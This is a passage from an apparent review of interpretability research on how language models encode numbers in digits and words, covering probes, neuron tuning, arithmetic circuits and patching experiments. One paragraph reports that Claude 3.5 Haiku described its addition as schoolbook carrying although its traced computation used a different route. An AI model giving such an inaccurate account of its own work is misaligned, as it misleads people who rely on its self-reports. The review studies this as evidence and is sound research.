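Poor transfer can be just as misleading. If digits instead produce (x, x) and words produce (x, 0), the first value is a perfect shared code. But for a probe trained only on digits, the two values are equally useful, and the penalty is smallest when the probe splits its weight evenly between them. The probe then outputs half the true logarithm for numbers written in words, so it decodes "one thousand" as about 32.

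| How the states store x | Digits | Words | Weights after training on both | Weights after training on digits | Digit-trained probe reads words as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate codes | (x, 0) | (0, x) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Shared code plus an extra copy for digits | (x, x) | (x, 0) | (1, 0) | (½, ½) | x/2 |

Yuchi and colleagues' joint score of 0.998 therefore doesn't rule out separate codes, and their transfer scores of 0.56 and 0.34 don't rule out a shared one. They make a similar point when they describe the single-notation probes as underdetermined. A better test would be to train a probe on two notations and try it on a third, such as number words. There is no reason to expect a probe that merely adds up two separate codes to work on the third notation, but a probe that detects a value common to the first two might well work.

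Separate codes for digits and words could still function as one. If the model's next layer also adds the two values with weights (1, 1), everything after that layer receives the same magnitude from either notation. A probe cannot show whether the model does this, because the probe uses its own weights, so testing it requires an intervention.

### What probes read and what models answer

Yuchi and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to read from the last token of the question whether the first number was larger. The classifier was right at least 93.5% of the time in every model. But when the researchers showed the same models one solved example and then asked for the answer, the models were right only 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

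| Model | Classifier | Model's own answers | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 96.4% | 50.0% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4% | 50.8% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 93.5% | 53.4% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.8% | 55.1% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 95.6% | 57.8% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 97.4% | 64.2% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
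| Qwen3 8B | 98.9% | 70.0% | 96.2% | 99.0% |

GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model from 2025 that answers without step-by-step reasoning, got 94.2% right, and GPT-4.1 mini got 92.1%. OpenAI does not release either model's hidden states, so nobody outside the company can check whether a similar gap exists inside them.

The comparison between classifier and model is not quite fair, because the classifier learned from 8,000 questions with correct answers, while the model saw one example. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always answered with the second number. Swapping the two numbers in the example made Llama 2 always answer with the first instead, so it was evidently copying the answer's position from the example rather than comparing the numbers. All the models improved with more examples, up to about five.

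Fine-tuning the models on the same 8,000 questions as the classifiers raised their average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%, compared with 96.4% for the classifiers. Most of the original gap therefore seems to reflect a lack of training on the task. The models' states contained the information needed to answer, but the models did not use it before fine-tuning.

Yuchi and colleagues then tested whether better internal representations lead to better answers. They trained the model and the classifier together, using

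total loss = loss on the model's answer + 0.02 × loss of the classifier.

Average accuracy rose further, to 94.8%, which removed 38% of the remaining errors, although Llama 3.1 did slightly worse. The researchers see this as evidence of a causal link, but it is weak evidence that magnitude plays a role. The classifier's target is the correct answer, so adding its loss trains the model on that answer a second time, at an earlier layer. When the researchers instead added the magnitude probes' loss, accuracy did not improve. They suspect that the magnitudes were already accurate enough on these questions.

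The classifier can also succeed without a shared magnitude. The two-value example extends to four values: one for the first number in digits, one for the first number in scientific notation, and the same pair for the second number. Weights of (1, 1, −1, −1) give the difference between the two logarithms whatever the notation. The model may also have compared the numerals digit by digit. In four of the seven models, comparing the two magnitudes that the probes recovered was no better than guessing when the numbers were within about 15% of each other. The classifier was much more accurate on these close pairs, so those models had presumably already compared the numbers by some more precise method.

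Timing may explain part of the gap. The models whose first three layers gave the most accurate probes also answered the most questions correctly, but the magnitude of a number in scientific notation was easiest to read near the top of the network, where few layers remain to use it. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that the information arrives too late to help. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across seven models, tested with one wording of the question and only positive exponents.

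### Separate regions with the same order

A model may represent digits and number words in different regions of its internal space but arrange them in the same order within each region. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, found signs of this for the numbers from 1 to 9. They placed the numbers in sentences such as "I have a total of 3 apples" and "A number bigger than two is three", and took the hidden states from three quarters of the way through each of four models. In a two-dimensional map of BERT's states, digits and words formed separate groups, but the numbers seemed to follow a similar order in each. BERT is a language model from 2018. The layouts of digits and words were also nearly parallel in Qwen2.5-Math, a newer model trained on mathematical text.

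If the layouts were exactly parallel, a constant shift c would connect them:

h("three") = h("3") + c,

with the same c for every number. A linear probe trained on digits would then misread every word by the same amount, w · c. If the probe predicts logarithms, all its readings would be wrong by the same factor, and a single correction would fix them. No such correction would help with the separate codes (x, 0) and (0, x). On Yuchi and colleagues' numbers, a shift by a factor of about 30 could by itself lower R² from 1 to 0.56, so an R² alone cannot distinguish a shifted code from a different one. Researchers should also report the correlation.

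The maps are weak evidence for a parallel layout. The BERT map uses t-SNE, which keeps close neighbours together but can distort the distances and directions between groups. The Qwen2.5-Math map captures only a small part of the variation in the states. Odd and even numbers in Qwen2.5-Math also fell on opposite sides of one axis in both notations, but the researchers seem to have fitted that axis to both notations together. If so, the axis could combine two separate codes, as a joint probe could.

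Hu and colleagues also report precise alignment scores, but these compare tasks and not notations. One score comes from Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rotates and rescales one set of points X to match another set Y as closely as possible, and measures the remaining mismatch:

M² = min ‖sXR + t − Y‖²,

where s is the scale, R the rotation and t the shift. The average mismatch was about 0.010, against 0.077 to 0.273 when the researchers shuffled the numbers. Both X and Y came from digits, for example in sentences about counting and sentences about addition. The low mismatch therefore shows that the digits from 1 to 9 keep their arrangement from task to task. Their other scores, which find that the tasks use mostly different directions but can be mapped onto each other, likewise use only digits.

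The same analysis with digits as X and words as Y would directly measure how well the two notations match. A close match would not prove that the model connects them. The fastText distances for Italian digits and number words suggest that a model could learn two number lines separately and still give them the same shape, in which case Procrustes analysis would align them almost perfectly.

### From digits to words without retraining

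The clearest case of a probe that transfers comes from an older and smaller model, Pythia 1.4B. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied attention heads that turn an item into the next one in its sequence, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or 2 into 3. They trained a linear probe on numbers written in digits to read a number's last digit from its token's state after the first layer. They applied the probe to 102 tokens of other kinds, including number words, months, days and letters. For 94 of them, it gave the last digit of the item's position in its sequence, reading "twelve" as 2, for example. Because the probe was trained only on digits, it could not have combined separate codes for different notations.

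Gould and colleagues also tested whether these states have the parallel structure that Hu and colleagues' maps suggest. If they do, the state for item i of sequence s is a sum,

h(i, s) = v(i) + v(s),

where v(i) records the position and v(s) the sequence. The researchers learned to separate the two parts using digits, number words, months and similar tokens, and then tried Roman numerals, which had not been in the training data. They took the position from a Roman numeral and the sequence from the word "one". The combined state was closest to the correct number word for nine of the twelve numerals from I to XII. The three exceptions were I, V and X, which are also letters. When the researchers used the digit 1 in place of "one", these produced 9, 22 and 24, their places in the alphabet.

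This is good evidence that digits, words and Roman numerals share a code, but it may be a code for order rather than quantity, since February and the letter B share it with 2 and "two". In informal tests, though, the position part of "triangle" gave 3 and that of "week" gave 7, which hints at quantity. The separation was also imperfect, because the recombined states did not always work as input to the head that finds the next item. The test used only single-token words, whereas the model has to assemble the value of "five hundred and eighty" or 5.8 × 10² across several tokens. That may be why transfer looked so much better here than in Yuchi and colleagues' experiment.

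### Do single neurons respond to both 17 and "seventeen"?

In an August 2026 audit, *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen examined individual neurons in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models a sentence for every number from 1 to 40, first in digits ("The number is 17") and then in words. They plotted each neuron's activity against the number to get a tuning curve. They selected neurons whose curves for digits were bell-shaped, meaning that the neuron responds most to some number in the middle of the range and less to numbers on either side. They then correlated each of these neurons' curves for digits with its curve for words.

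| Model family | Models | Average correlation between the two curves |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4 | 0.64 to 0.69 |
| Mistral | 2 | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| Phi | 2 | 0.59 to 0.68 |
| Gemma | 2 | 0.51 to 0.69 |
| Qwen | 7 | 0.01 to 0.64 |

In one neuron of Llama 3.1 8B that responded most to numbers near 18, the response curves for the two notations almost coincided, with a correlation of 0.96. The average correlations are much less striking, because randomly chosen neurons already had correlations of 0.30 to 0.51. Wu, Zhao and Chen describe the number-tuned neurons in Llama, Phi and Mistral as partly independent of notation. Their average correlation was well above that of random neurons in Phi, but only modestly above it in Ministral 8B, one of the two Mistral models.

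The researchers selected neurons for their response to digits, so some will have looked well tuned by chance, and those neurons' curves for words should match their curves for digits less well. But digits and English words have a similar structure. For example, the numbers from 21 to 29 all start with "2" in digits and "twenty" in words. A neuron that had merely learned to associate those two symbols would have similar curves for both notations without responding to quantity. This could also help explain why random neurons scored so high. Wu, Zhao and Chen suggest using inputs without number symbols to separate quantity from symbol.

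The kinds of neurons the audit found also depended on how it selected them. When the researchers ranked neurons by how closely their activity followed a straight line, they found only neurons whose activity rises or falls steadily with the number. They found bell-shaped neurons in every model once they allowed for curves. Their summary of transfer between notations covers only the bell-shaped neurons, so it doesn't show how well the steadily rising or falling ones transfer, even though these seem the more natural basis for a linear magnitude code.

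The weak results in Qwen have no obvious explanation. Qwen3 and Mistral's Tekken tokenizer both split 17 into two tokens, which might prevent a neuron from responding to the whole number, yet the Mistral models scored well. In Llama, Phi and Mistral, 73% to 83% of neurons had a correlation above 0.5, but that proportion depends on a threshold the researchers call arbitrary. They also did not change the activity of any number neuron, so the audit can't show that models use these neurons to answer questions.

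### Number words in other languages

Number words in other languages offer more notations to compare, but early work did not test for transfer between them. In *Probing for Multilingual Numerical Understanding in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Johnson, Mak and colleagues (2020) trained probes on three models of that period, using number words in English, Japanese, Danish and French. The probes could usually distinguish valid number words from scrambled ones such as "two hundred three and fifty", but mostly could not identify the larger of two number words accurately. The researchers left out digits so that a model could not succeed by merely translating words into them. The study shows that these models recorded little about the size of number words, but because each language had its own probe, it does not show whether the languages shared a representation.

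More recent work compares the neurons that help a model to produce an answer. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 models the same additions and subtractions in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each notation, they estimated how strongly each neuron favoured the model's answer to a problem such as 44 + 22 over its answer to 44 − 22, and kept the top 1%. They measured the overlap between two such sets A and B as

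J = (neurons in both A and B) / (neurons in A or B).

The overlap with digits averaged 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. Since the sets are the same size, this means about 25%, 14% and 13% of the neurons for digits were also in the set for words, compared with 1% expected by chance. The models also solved more problems in languages with more overlap, and they were more likely to solve a given problem when it engaged the neurons for digits.

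The notations therefore share some of the neurons that matter most, but most of these neurons differ. de Varda and colleagues measured neurons only at the last token of the problem, just before the answer. Some of the difference may come from preparing to write the answer in words instead of digits, or from replacing "+" with "plus". The experiment also provides little evidence about how a model represents each operand, because the researchers changed the operation but not the operands.

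The components a model uses for both notations need not be specific to numbers. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) identified the attention heads that Llama 2 7B needed to continue sequences of number words. When they disabled these heads, the model failed all 50 of the two-digit additions they gave it in digits, compared with about a third when they disabled random heads. Disabling the heads it needed to continue sequences of months had the same effect. The number-word heads evidently matter for both digits and words, but perhaps because they help the model follow any ordered sequence.

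Low accuracy on number words depends partly on which models and tasks researchers choose. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026), recent open models lost at most 0.3 percentage points on word problems when numbers from 2 to 12 appeared as words. By contrast, *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) reports average drops of 66% to 87% for digits in less common scripts.

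### Changing a digit answer with number words

The study that proposed the semantic hub comes closest to a causal test across notations. Wu, Yu and colleagues first compared hidden states for short expressions. As they predicted, "5+3" was closer to "five plus three" than to other expressions in words, mainly in the early and middle layers. They point out that this could happen simply because each digit lies near its own word. A stronger sign of a shared representation is that "5+3" was also closer to "two plus six", which has the same value but different numbers, than to expressions with different values.

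They then used number words to change an answer in digits. Given "4=1+", Llama 2 and Llama 3 would normally continue with 3. The researchers took the hidden state at the end of a sentence such as "Eight equals to five plus", where the next word should be "three", and a similar state for "two". To turn the 3 into a 2, they added the difference between the two states to the model's state at the plus sign. In the best case, the model wrote the smaller number followed by "+1" in more than 90% of 846 problems, giving "4=1+2+1" in this example.

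The direction that changes "three" to "two" in words therefore also changes 3 to 2 in digits. But the researchers intervened late, at layer 25 of 32 in Llama 3 and layer 30 of 32 in Llama 2. By then the model is selecting its output, and the direction may work for both notations only at that stage. The added "+1" does not prove that the intervention changed a deeper calculation, because after writing "4=1+2" the model can use those digits to compute the missing 1. The experiment also changed a number that the model was about to write, not one in its input.

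Researchers have done the more direct experiment with ordinary nouns. In *RomanLens* (2025), a model translates "sun" from French into Hindi while the experimenter copies in the state from a translation of "elephant" between other languages. When the copied state comes from the first half of the network, the model writes the Hindi word for elephant. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) uses the same method to follow how shared concepts emerge during training. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) and *Beyond Language* (2026) patch between problem formats, but neither isolates the state of a single numeral.

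No published study seems to have replaced the state of a digit numeral with that of a number word, or the reverse, and then checked the model's calculation. Zhu and colleagues found that copying a state in Mistral replaced only a single digit, so swapping in a number word's state would probably fail there for reasons unrelated to notation. Llama 3 is a better candidate because short numbers and words such as "nine" usually take one token each.

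The experimenter could then repeat the earlier test, copying the model's internal state for "nine" over its state for the 7 in 7 + 5. Copying the state for the digit 9 instead would provide a baseline for how often the swap works when the notation stays the same. If digits and words lie in parallel regions, copying "nine" unchanged might fail because its state also encodes that the number was a word. The experimenter should therefore also try the swap after subtracting the average difference between word and digit states from the state for "nine". If the swap worked only after this correction, the model would arrange numbers the same way in both notations, but its use of that arrangement would still depend on the notation.

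## Does the same machinery do the sum however the problem is written?

Researchers need to know how a model adds before they can tell whether it adds digits and number words in the same way. They have proposed four main accounts of how a model reaches an answer without writing out any steps. All four involve attention heads and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a bank of neurons in each layer that processes the information the heads bring in. The components that contribute most to a model's performance on a task are called its circuit for that task.

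### Rotating a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models adding whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J 6B got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia 6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. In each model, the hidden state for a number a was close to a helix with several circles, which nine functions describe:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

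Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by combining turns, as on FoNE's dials. For 36 + 59, the circle with period 10 has 36 at 0.6 of a turn and 59 at 0.9. These add up to 1.5 turns, which ends at the 0.5 position, so the answer ends in 5. On the circle with period 100, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn add up to 0.95, the position for 95. 195 has the same position on this circle, but the straight-line part of the helix can separate it from 95.

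The hidden state contains cosines and sines, not angles, so the model cannot simply add the turns. It would need something like the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y.

With period 10, 36 gives the angle x = 216° and 59 gives y = 324°. The right-hand side is then −0.65 − 0.35 = −1, which is the cosine of 180°, or half a turn.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's state for the first number in a different sum with the fitted helix for a. They then measured how much this raised the logit (a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities) of the answer to a + b. At the best layer, the helix raised the logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's real state for a. The circles without the straight line raised it by 6.83, and a polynomial in a by only 3.09. The circles therefore carry most of what GPT-J needs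 for addition. But the circle with period 100 also records the size of numbers below 100, so the circles are not purely a code for digits.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn that helix into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the helices, so it remains a hypothesis that the model uses the trigonometric identity. The helix for the sum also influenced the answer less in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, than in the other two.

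### Neurons that each recognise a pattern

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) think that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than any single procedure, with many neurons each responding to a simple numerical pattern. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and two Llama 3 models on short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". One neuron in Llama 3 8B, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range.

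That neuron cannot pick out 158 alone, but several neurons together can. Suppose a second neuron boosts even results and a third boosts results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit all three patterns. A fourth neuron that boosts results from 140 to 165 would give 158 the highest total. Each neuron has to detect its pattern from the two operands, so the model does calculate, but through many partial tests.

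Llama 3 8B could answer correctly with about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, in its middle and late layers. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one pattern. The criterion was fairly loose, requiring only more than 60% overlap between the problems that most activated a neuron and the problems that fit the pattern. For each operation, about 45% of the important neurons were important only for that operation.

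### A rough sum and an exact last digit

Researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They tracked features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that a second network learns to pick out, and found two paths. One path uses approximate sizes, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other uses last digits, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92. The model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits and uses the rough estimate to get the remaining digits, so it does not need to carry the 1.

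When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. But their trace of the answer showed the same two paths as before, so a model's description of its own arithmetic is poor evidence of how it adds.

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) had already proposed a similar division of labour, in which MLPs mainly approximate the size of the answer and attention layers mainly work out remainders, such as whether the answer is odd or even. But in GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 11 of the 20 most important attention heads carried the two numbers to the last token and 5 passed the finished sum to the output, which leaves most of the adding to the MLPs. The results may differ because the earlier study worked mainly with a version of GPT-2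 trained further on arithmetic.

### A separate path for each digit

*Modular Arithmetic* reported separate pathways for units, tens and hundreds, and tested them in Llama 3 8B by trying to change one digit of an answer at a time. The researchers looked for neurons whose activity distinguishes the small sums in one position, such as 7 + 1 in the units. They then ran the model on 347 + 231, which equals 578, but replaced the activity of the units neurons with their activity on 261 + 512, which equals 773. The model answered 573, with only the last digit changed.

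The same thing happened in 51% of 200 such pairs. Patching the tens neurons changed only the tens digit in 33% of pairs, and patching the hundreds neurons changed only the hundreds digit in 68.5%. The rates were lower in Llama 3 70B, between 15% and 33.5%. The groups were also large. On average, about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to one of them, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only 1.5% to produce whole answers.

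None of these sums involved a carry. The researchers then copied the units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 carries a 1, into the run on 347 + 231 = 578. If those neurons also passed on the carry, the answer should have changed to 582. It shifted mostly towards 572, without the carry, so some other mechanism must handle carries. The account does not yet explain that mechanism.

### Magnitude or digits?

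| Account | Works on magnitude | Works on digits or remainders |
|---|---|---|
| Helix | Straight line and circle with period 100 | Circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 |
| Bag of heuristics | Neurons for ranges, such as 150 to 180 | Neurons for remainders and digit patterns |
| Two paths | Rough sum | Last digit |
| Digit positions | Nothing | Every digit |

The first three accounts combine magnitude with decimal structure and may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that favours results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 behaves as if its activity depended on the circle with period 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activity of GPT-J's most important neurons rises and falls with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

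*Modular Arithmetic* suggests instead that at least some heuristic neurons are parts of the digit paths. For example, a neuron for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group, and a neuron for even results belonged to the units group. The researchers examined only the 20 highest-ranked neurons per group in each layer, and judged the patterns by eye. The 900 to 999 neuron also doesn't distinguish digits from size, since those results both start with 9 and are large. Ranges that cross a hundreds boundary would be more informative, because a neuron that responds equally to all results from 280 to 320 tracks size, whereas a neuron for the hundreds digit should change abruptly at 300. The rough path in Claude does group numbers across a digit boundary, since it treats 59 as a number near 60.

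All these studies used sums written in digits. They help explain how a model adds, but they don't show whether it uses the same machinery when the numbers are written as words.

### Addition without a written sum

Anthropic's researchers found that Claude's feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 also responds in texts that contain no sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, the feature was active where the model had to predict the minute a measurement ended. It had started at minute 6 and earlier measurements had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the likely answer was 45. The feature was also active in a table of costs that rose steadily from month to month.

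In one causal test, the model had to supply the year for a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, so the model was evidently using the feature to work out the year. The citation doesn't contain 1959, so the model must have recalled it from memory, and the addition cannot depend on how the text writes that number. However, the feature still works with last digits.

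Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Arithmetic in the Wild* when they asked Llama 3.1 8B which month comes six months after August. The model adds six to eight, August's number, to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It does this even though its hidden states arrange the months in a circle, which it could have moved halfway round. The waves it uses for the sum have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal addition, rather than 12, the number of months in a year.

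Neither "six" nor "August" contains a digit, so this is good evidence that Llama can convert other expressions into the form its adding machinery uses. That form is decimal, like the abstract code McCloskey proposed for people. The result also fits Gould and colleagues' finding that digits, number words and months share a code for position. The result may not extend to multi-token numerals such as "two hundred and twenty-six".

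### Equations, word problems and code

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether models use the same neurons for equations, word problems and Python code. They used three Llama 3 models, with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Every problem had two operands and a single-token answer. The figures below are for the largest model, but the smaller ones showed the same trends.

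For each format and operation, the researchers took 100 problems the model had solved correctly. One neuron at a time, they replaced its activity at the last token with its activity on a different problem, and measured how far this moved the model away from its answer. Doing this for every neuron would have taken too long, so they first used a faster approximation to select 2,000 candidates in each layer from 16 upwards.

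The lists for the three formats overlapped most when the researchers compared the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer, and less when they compared longer lists. The most important neurons therefore tend to be shared by all three formats, while lower-ranked ones depend more on the format. For addition, the three formats shared 784 neurons.

The researchers then tested what the model could do with only the shared neurons, and what it could do without them. In the keep-only test, they replaced the activity of all other MLP neurons in the late layers with its average over many problems. In the knockout test, they did this to the shared neurons alone. They scored the results as

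faithfulness = (s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀),

where s is the relative strength of the correct answer's logit during the test, s₁ its strength in the intact model, and s₀ its strength when averages replace every component.

With roughly 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer, faithfulness on addition and subtraction came close to the full model's. Multiplication and division improved more gradually. Knocking out the shared neurons quickly lowered the score, while knocking out as many random neurons had little effect. Both tests left the earlier layers and all the attention heads intact. The results therefore show that the shared neurons are needed, and largely sufficient, for the MLPs' part in the last stage of the calculation. They do not show that the formats share the earlier stages.

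The researchers also looked at problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. Such cases are common in multiplication, where Llama 3 8B was right 96.9% of the time in Python, 75.4% in equations and 65.3% in word problems. When the model solved a problem in Python but failed on the equation, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected most of the failed equations. Copying the activity of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

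| Operation | Failed equations repaired | Neurons with exactly the same role in all formats | Same, expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Over 97% | 53.9% | 5.2% |
| Subtraction | Over 97% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Multiplication | 80% to 85% | 20.1% | 2.4% |
| Division | About 90% from word problems, less consistent from code | 24.8% | 2.1% |

The last two columns describe what the shared neurons do. The researchers classified each neuron separately in each format, using Nikankin and colleagues' patterns. On average, only 30.6% of the neurons had exactly the same role in all three formats. This understates the similarity, because a neuron can have several roles. A neuron that responds to a range of results and to even results in equations, but only to the range in code, counts as a mismatch even though one of its two roles is the same. The average overlap in roles across the three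 formats was 0.64, where 1 means identical, so the neurons' roles are similar across formats but often not the same.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that arithmetic in these models is "largely form-invariant at the neuron level", and that models fail in one format mostly because a shared circuit activates incorrectly, not because they use a different circuit. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, for two reasons.

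### Were the numbers always in digits?

The researchers chose Llama models because they encode numbers such as 226 as single tokens. "Two hundred and twenty-six" takes several tokens, so the operands were evidently in digits in all three formats. The study therefore varied the problem format but not the notation.

Sharing a circuit across formats is also easier than sharing one across notations. The model receives the same token for 226 in an equation, a story or a line of code, so it has to find the two operands and the operation but does not have to convert the numbers. Number words are different tokens, and the model must convert them before the same neurons can add them. A model could therefore pass every test in the study without being able to convert "two hundred and twenty-six" into a form those neurons can use.

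### Does the patch repair the calculation or deliver the answer?

The other difficulty is that the researchers intervened where the model may already have computed the answer. They copied activity at the last token from layer 16 upwards, and a probe could read the answer there from layer 19. Most of the shared neurons' roles also concerned the result rather than the operands (for addition, 81% of roles in code and 75% in word problems). Copying these neurons' activity from a successful run on 23 × 17 may therefore just copy 391 into the failed run. That would correct the answer even if the model does the calculation in completely different ways in the two formats, as long as it stores the answer in the same form in both.

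A donor with different operands could distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the researchers copy the neurons from 21 × 19 = 399 into the failed run on 23 × 17. The patch has delivered the donor's answer if the model then answers 399, and has repaired the calculation if it answers 391. Naganna and colleagues describe a control with mismatched operands but report results only for matching operands and random neurons. A low repair rate with mismatched operands would not settle the matter, because a patch that delivers 399 also fails to produce 391. The researchers would need to report how often the model gave the donor's answer.

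Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, designed a test that a copied answer could not pass. It uses the integers from 0 to 15, the letters from a to p, and the binary strings from 0000 to 1111. In one case, Shan gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the integer 3, asked for the next integer and for the previous one, and took the difference between the two hidden states. Shan then added this difference to the model's hidden state as it named the letter after i. Over all 16 starting points, such changes moved the model's answer from the next letter towards the previous one, here from j towards h. The integer answers were 4 and 2, which correspond to e and c, so the difference did not supply h directly. It may have encoded a switch from "next" to "previous", or only a shift two places back along a sequence, since 4 to 2 and j to h are both such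 shifts.

Of 36 planned combinations of symbols, operations and wordings, only this one passed both rounds of testing. Combinations that the model could not do reliably counted as failures, and only six qualified in the second round, so the result is less damaging than it sounds. Integers and binary strings were the only pair that changed the notation but kept the quantity, and none of the planned transfers between them passed both rounds.

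### Do number words use the circuit for digits?

de Varda and colleagues, who found that digits and English words share about a quarter of their most important neurons, also tested those neurons causally. The model read a problem such as "forty-four minus twenty-two equals". At the last token, the researchers overwrote the neurons that mattered most for digits with their activity from "forty-four plus twenty-two equals", and measured how far the model's preference moved from its answer to the subtraction towards its answer to the addition. The models tended to be right on the problems where this had the largest effect. The correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, and much larger than for random neurons.

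The neurons a model uses for digits therefore also matter when it solves problems written in words. But the copied activity came from another problem in words, so the experiment did not transfer a number from one notation to the other. The researchers also intervened at the last token, where the neurons may already carry the answer.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons important for any one notation helped predict which problems the model would solve in every other notation. Even the neurons for Italian words predicted success with digits, once the researchers had matched the samples for accuracy. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the model uses a shared arithmetic circuit for all the notations, "to different degrees". Neurons selected from digit problems that the model got wrong did not predict success on problems written in words, so the shared part seems to be related to calculating correctly.

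Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, report a closer match. They compared the circuits for expressions such as "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" in five models, defining a circuit by the connections between components instead of by neurons. The circuits for digits and words overlapped more than those for most other pairs of tasks, and they supported other tasks in similar ways. When the models had to spell out "2 * 1 + 3" in words without calculating it, they used a clearly different set of connections, so the circuit evidently depends more on the task than on the symbols the model reads.

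However, two tasks don't necessarily share arithmetic just because the circuit for one can do the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for spelling out an expression could also calculate it reasonably well. Kisako and colleagues suspect that fixing the circuit size at the top 2.5% of connections included some that spelling doesn't need. The effect weakened when they used the smallest circuit that could do its own task well.

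The size of the numbers may partly explain why the two studies differ. The examples in Kisako and colleagues' study use single digits, which are short, common words when written out. De Varda and colleagues used operands with two or three digits, which take several tokens when written as words. The studies also measured overlap differently, one in neurons at the last token and the other in connections across the network, so their figures are not directly comparable.

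De Varda and colleagues found that when a model only weakly engaged the neurons for digits on a problem written in words, its answer was almost always wrong, but strong engagement did not guarantee a right one. We would expect this if the same neurons do much of the adding for both notations, but the model sometimes fails to turn the words into a form they can use. We would also expect it if those neurons only help to write down an answer that other components have found.

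## What do wrong comparisons reveal about what a model compares?

A wrong answer reveals most about what a model compares when different methods would give different answers. Researchers have therefore written comparisons in which the value of the numbers favours one answer and their written form favours another, and counted how often models choose each. Marjieh and colleagues used whole numbers, and another group used lengths and masses in different units, such as 110 cm and 1.2 m.

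### Two measures of closeness

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, treats numbers as strings. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one string into the other. Turning 785 into 685 takes one replacement and turning it into 791 takes two, so 685 is closer to 785 than 791 is by this measure.

Marjieh and colleagues' other measure treats numbers as quantities on a logarithmic scale:

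d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|ln x − ln y|).

For positive numbers, this is the same as 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. (The researchers add 0.0001 to each number so that the formula also works for zero.) The distances are

785 and 685: 1 − 685/785 = 0.127
785 and 791: 1 − 785/791 = 0.008

By this measure, 791 is much closer.

### How models rate the similarity of numbers

Marjieh and colleagues asked six models from 2024 how similar two numbers are on a scale from 0 to 1. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral 8x22B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The questions covered every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, about a million per model. The researchers converted both distances into similarities and fitted

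rating = α + β × (similarity in digits) + γ × (similarity in value).

They repeated the test with a label on each number, as in int(785) or str(785). Programming languages use "int" for whole numbers and "str" for strings of characters, so the labels mark the digits as a number or as text. The table gives the share of the variation in the ratings (R²) that each distance explains, averaged over the six models.

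| Prompt | Logarithmic distance alone | Edit distance alone | Both | Gain from adding edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 785 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
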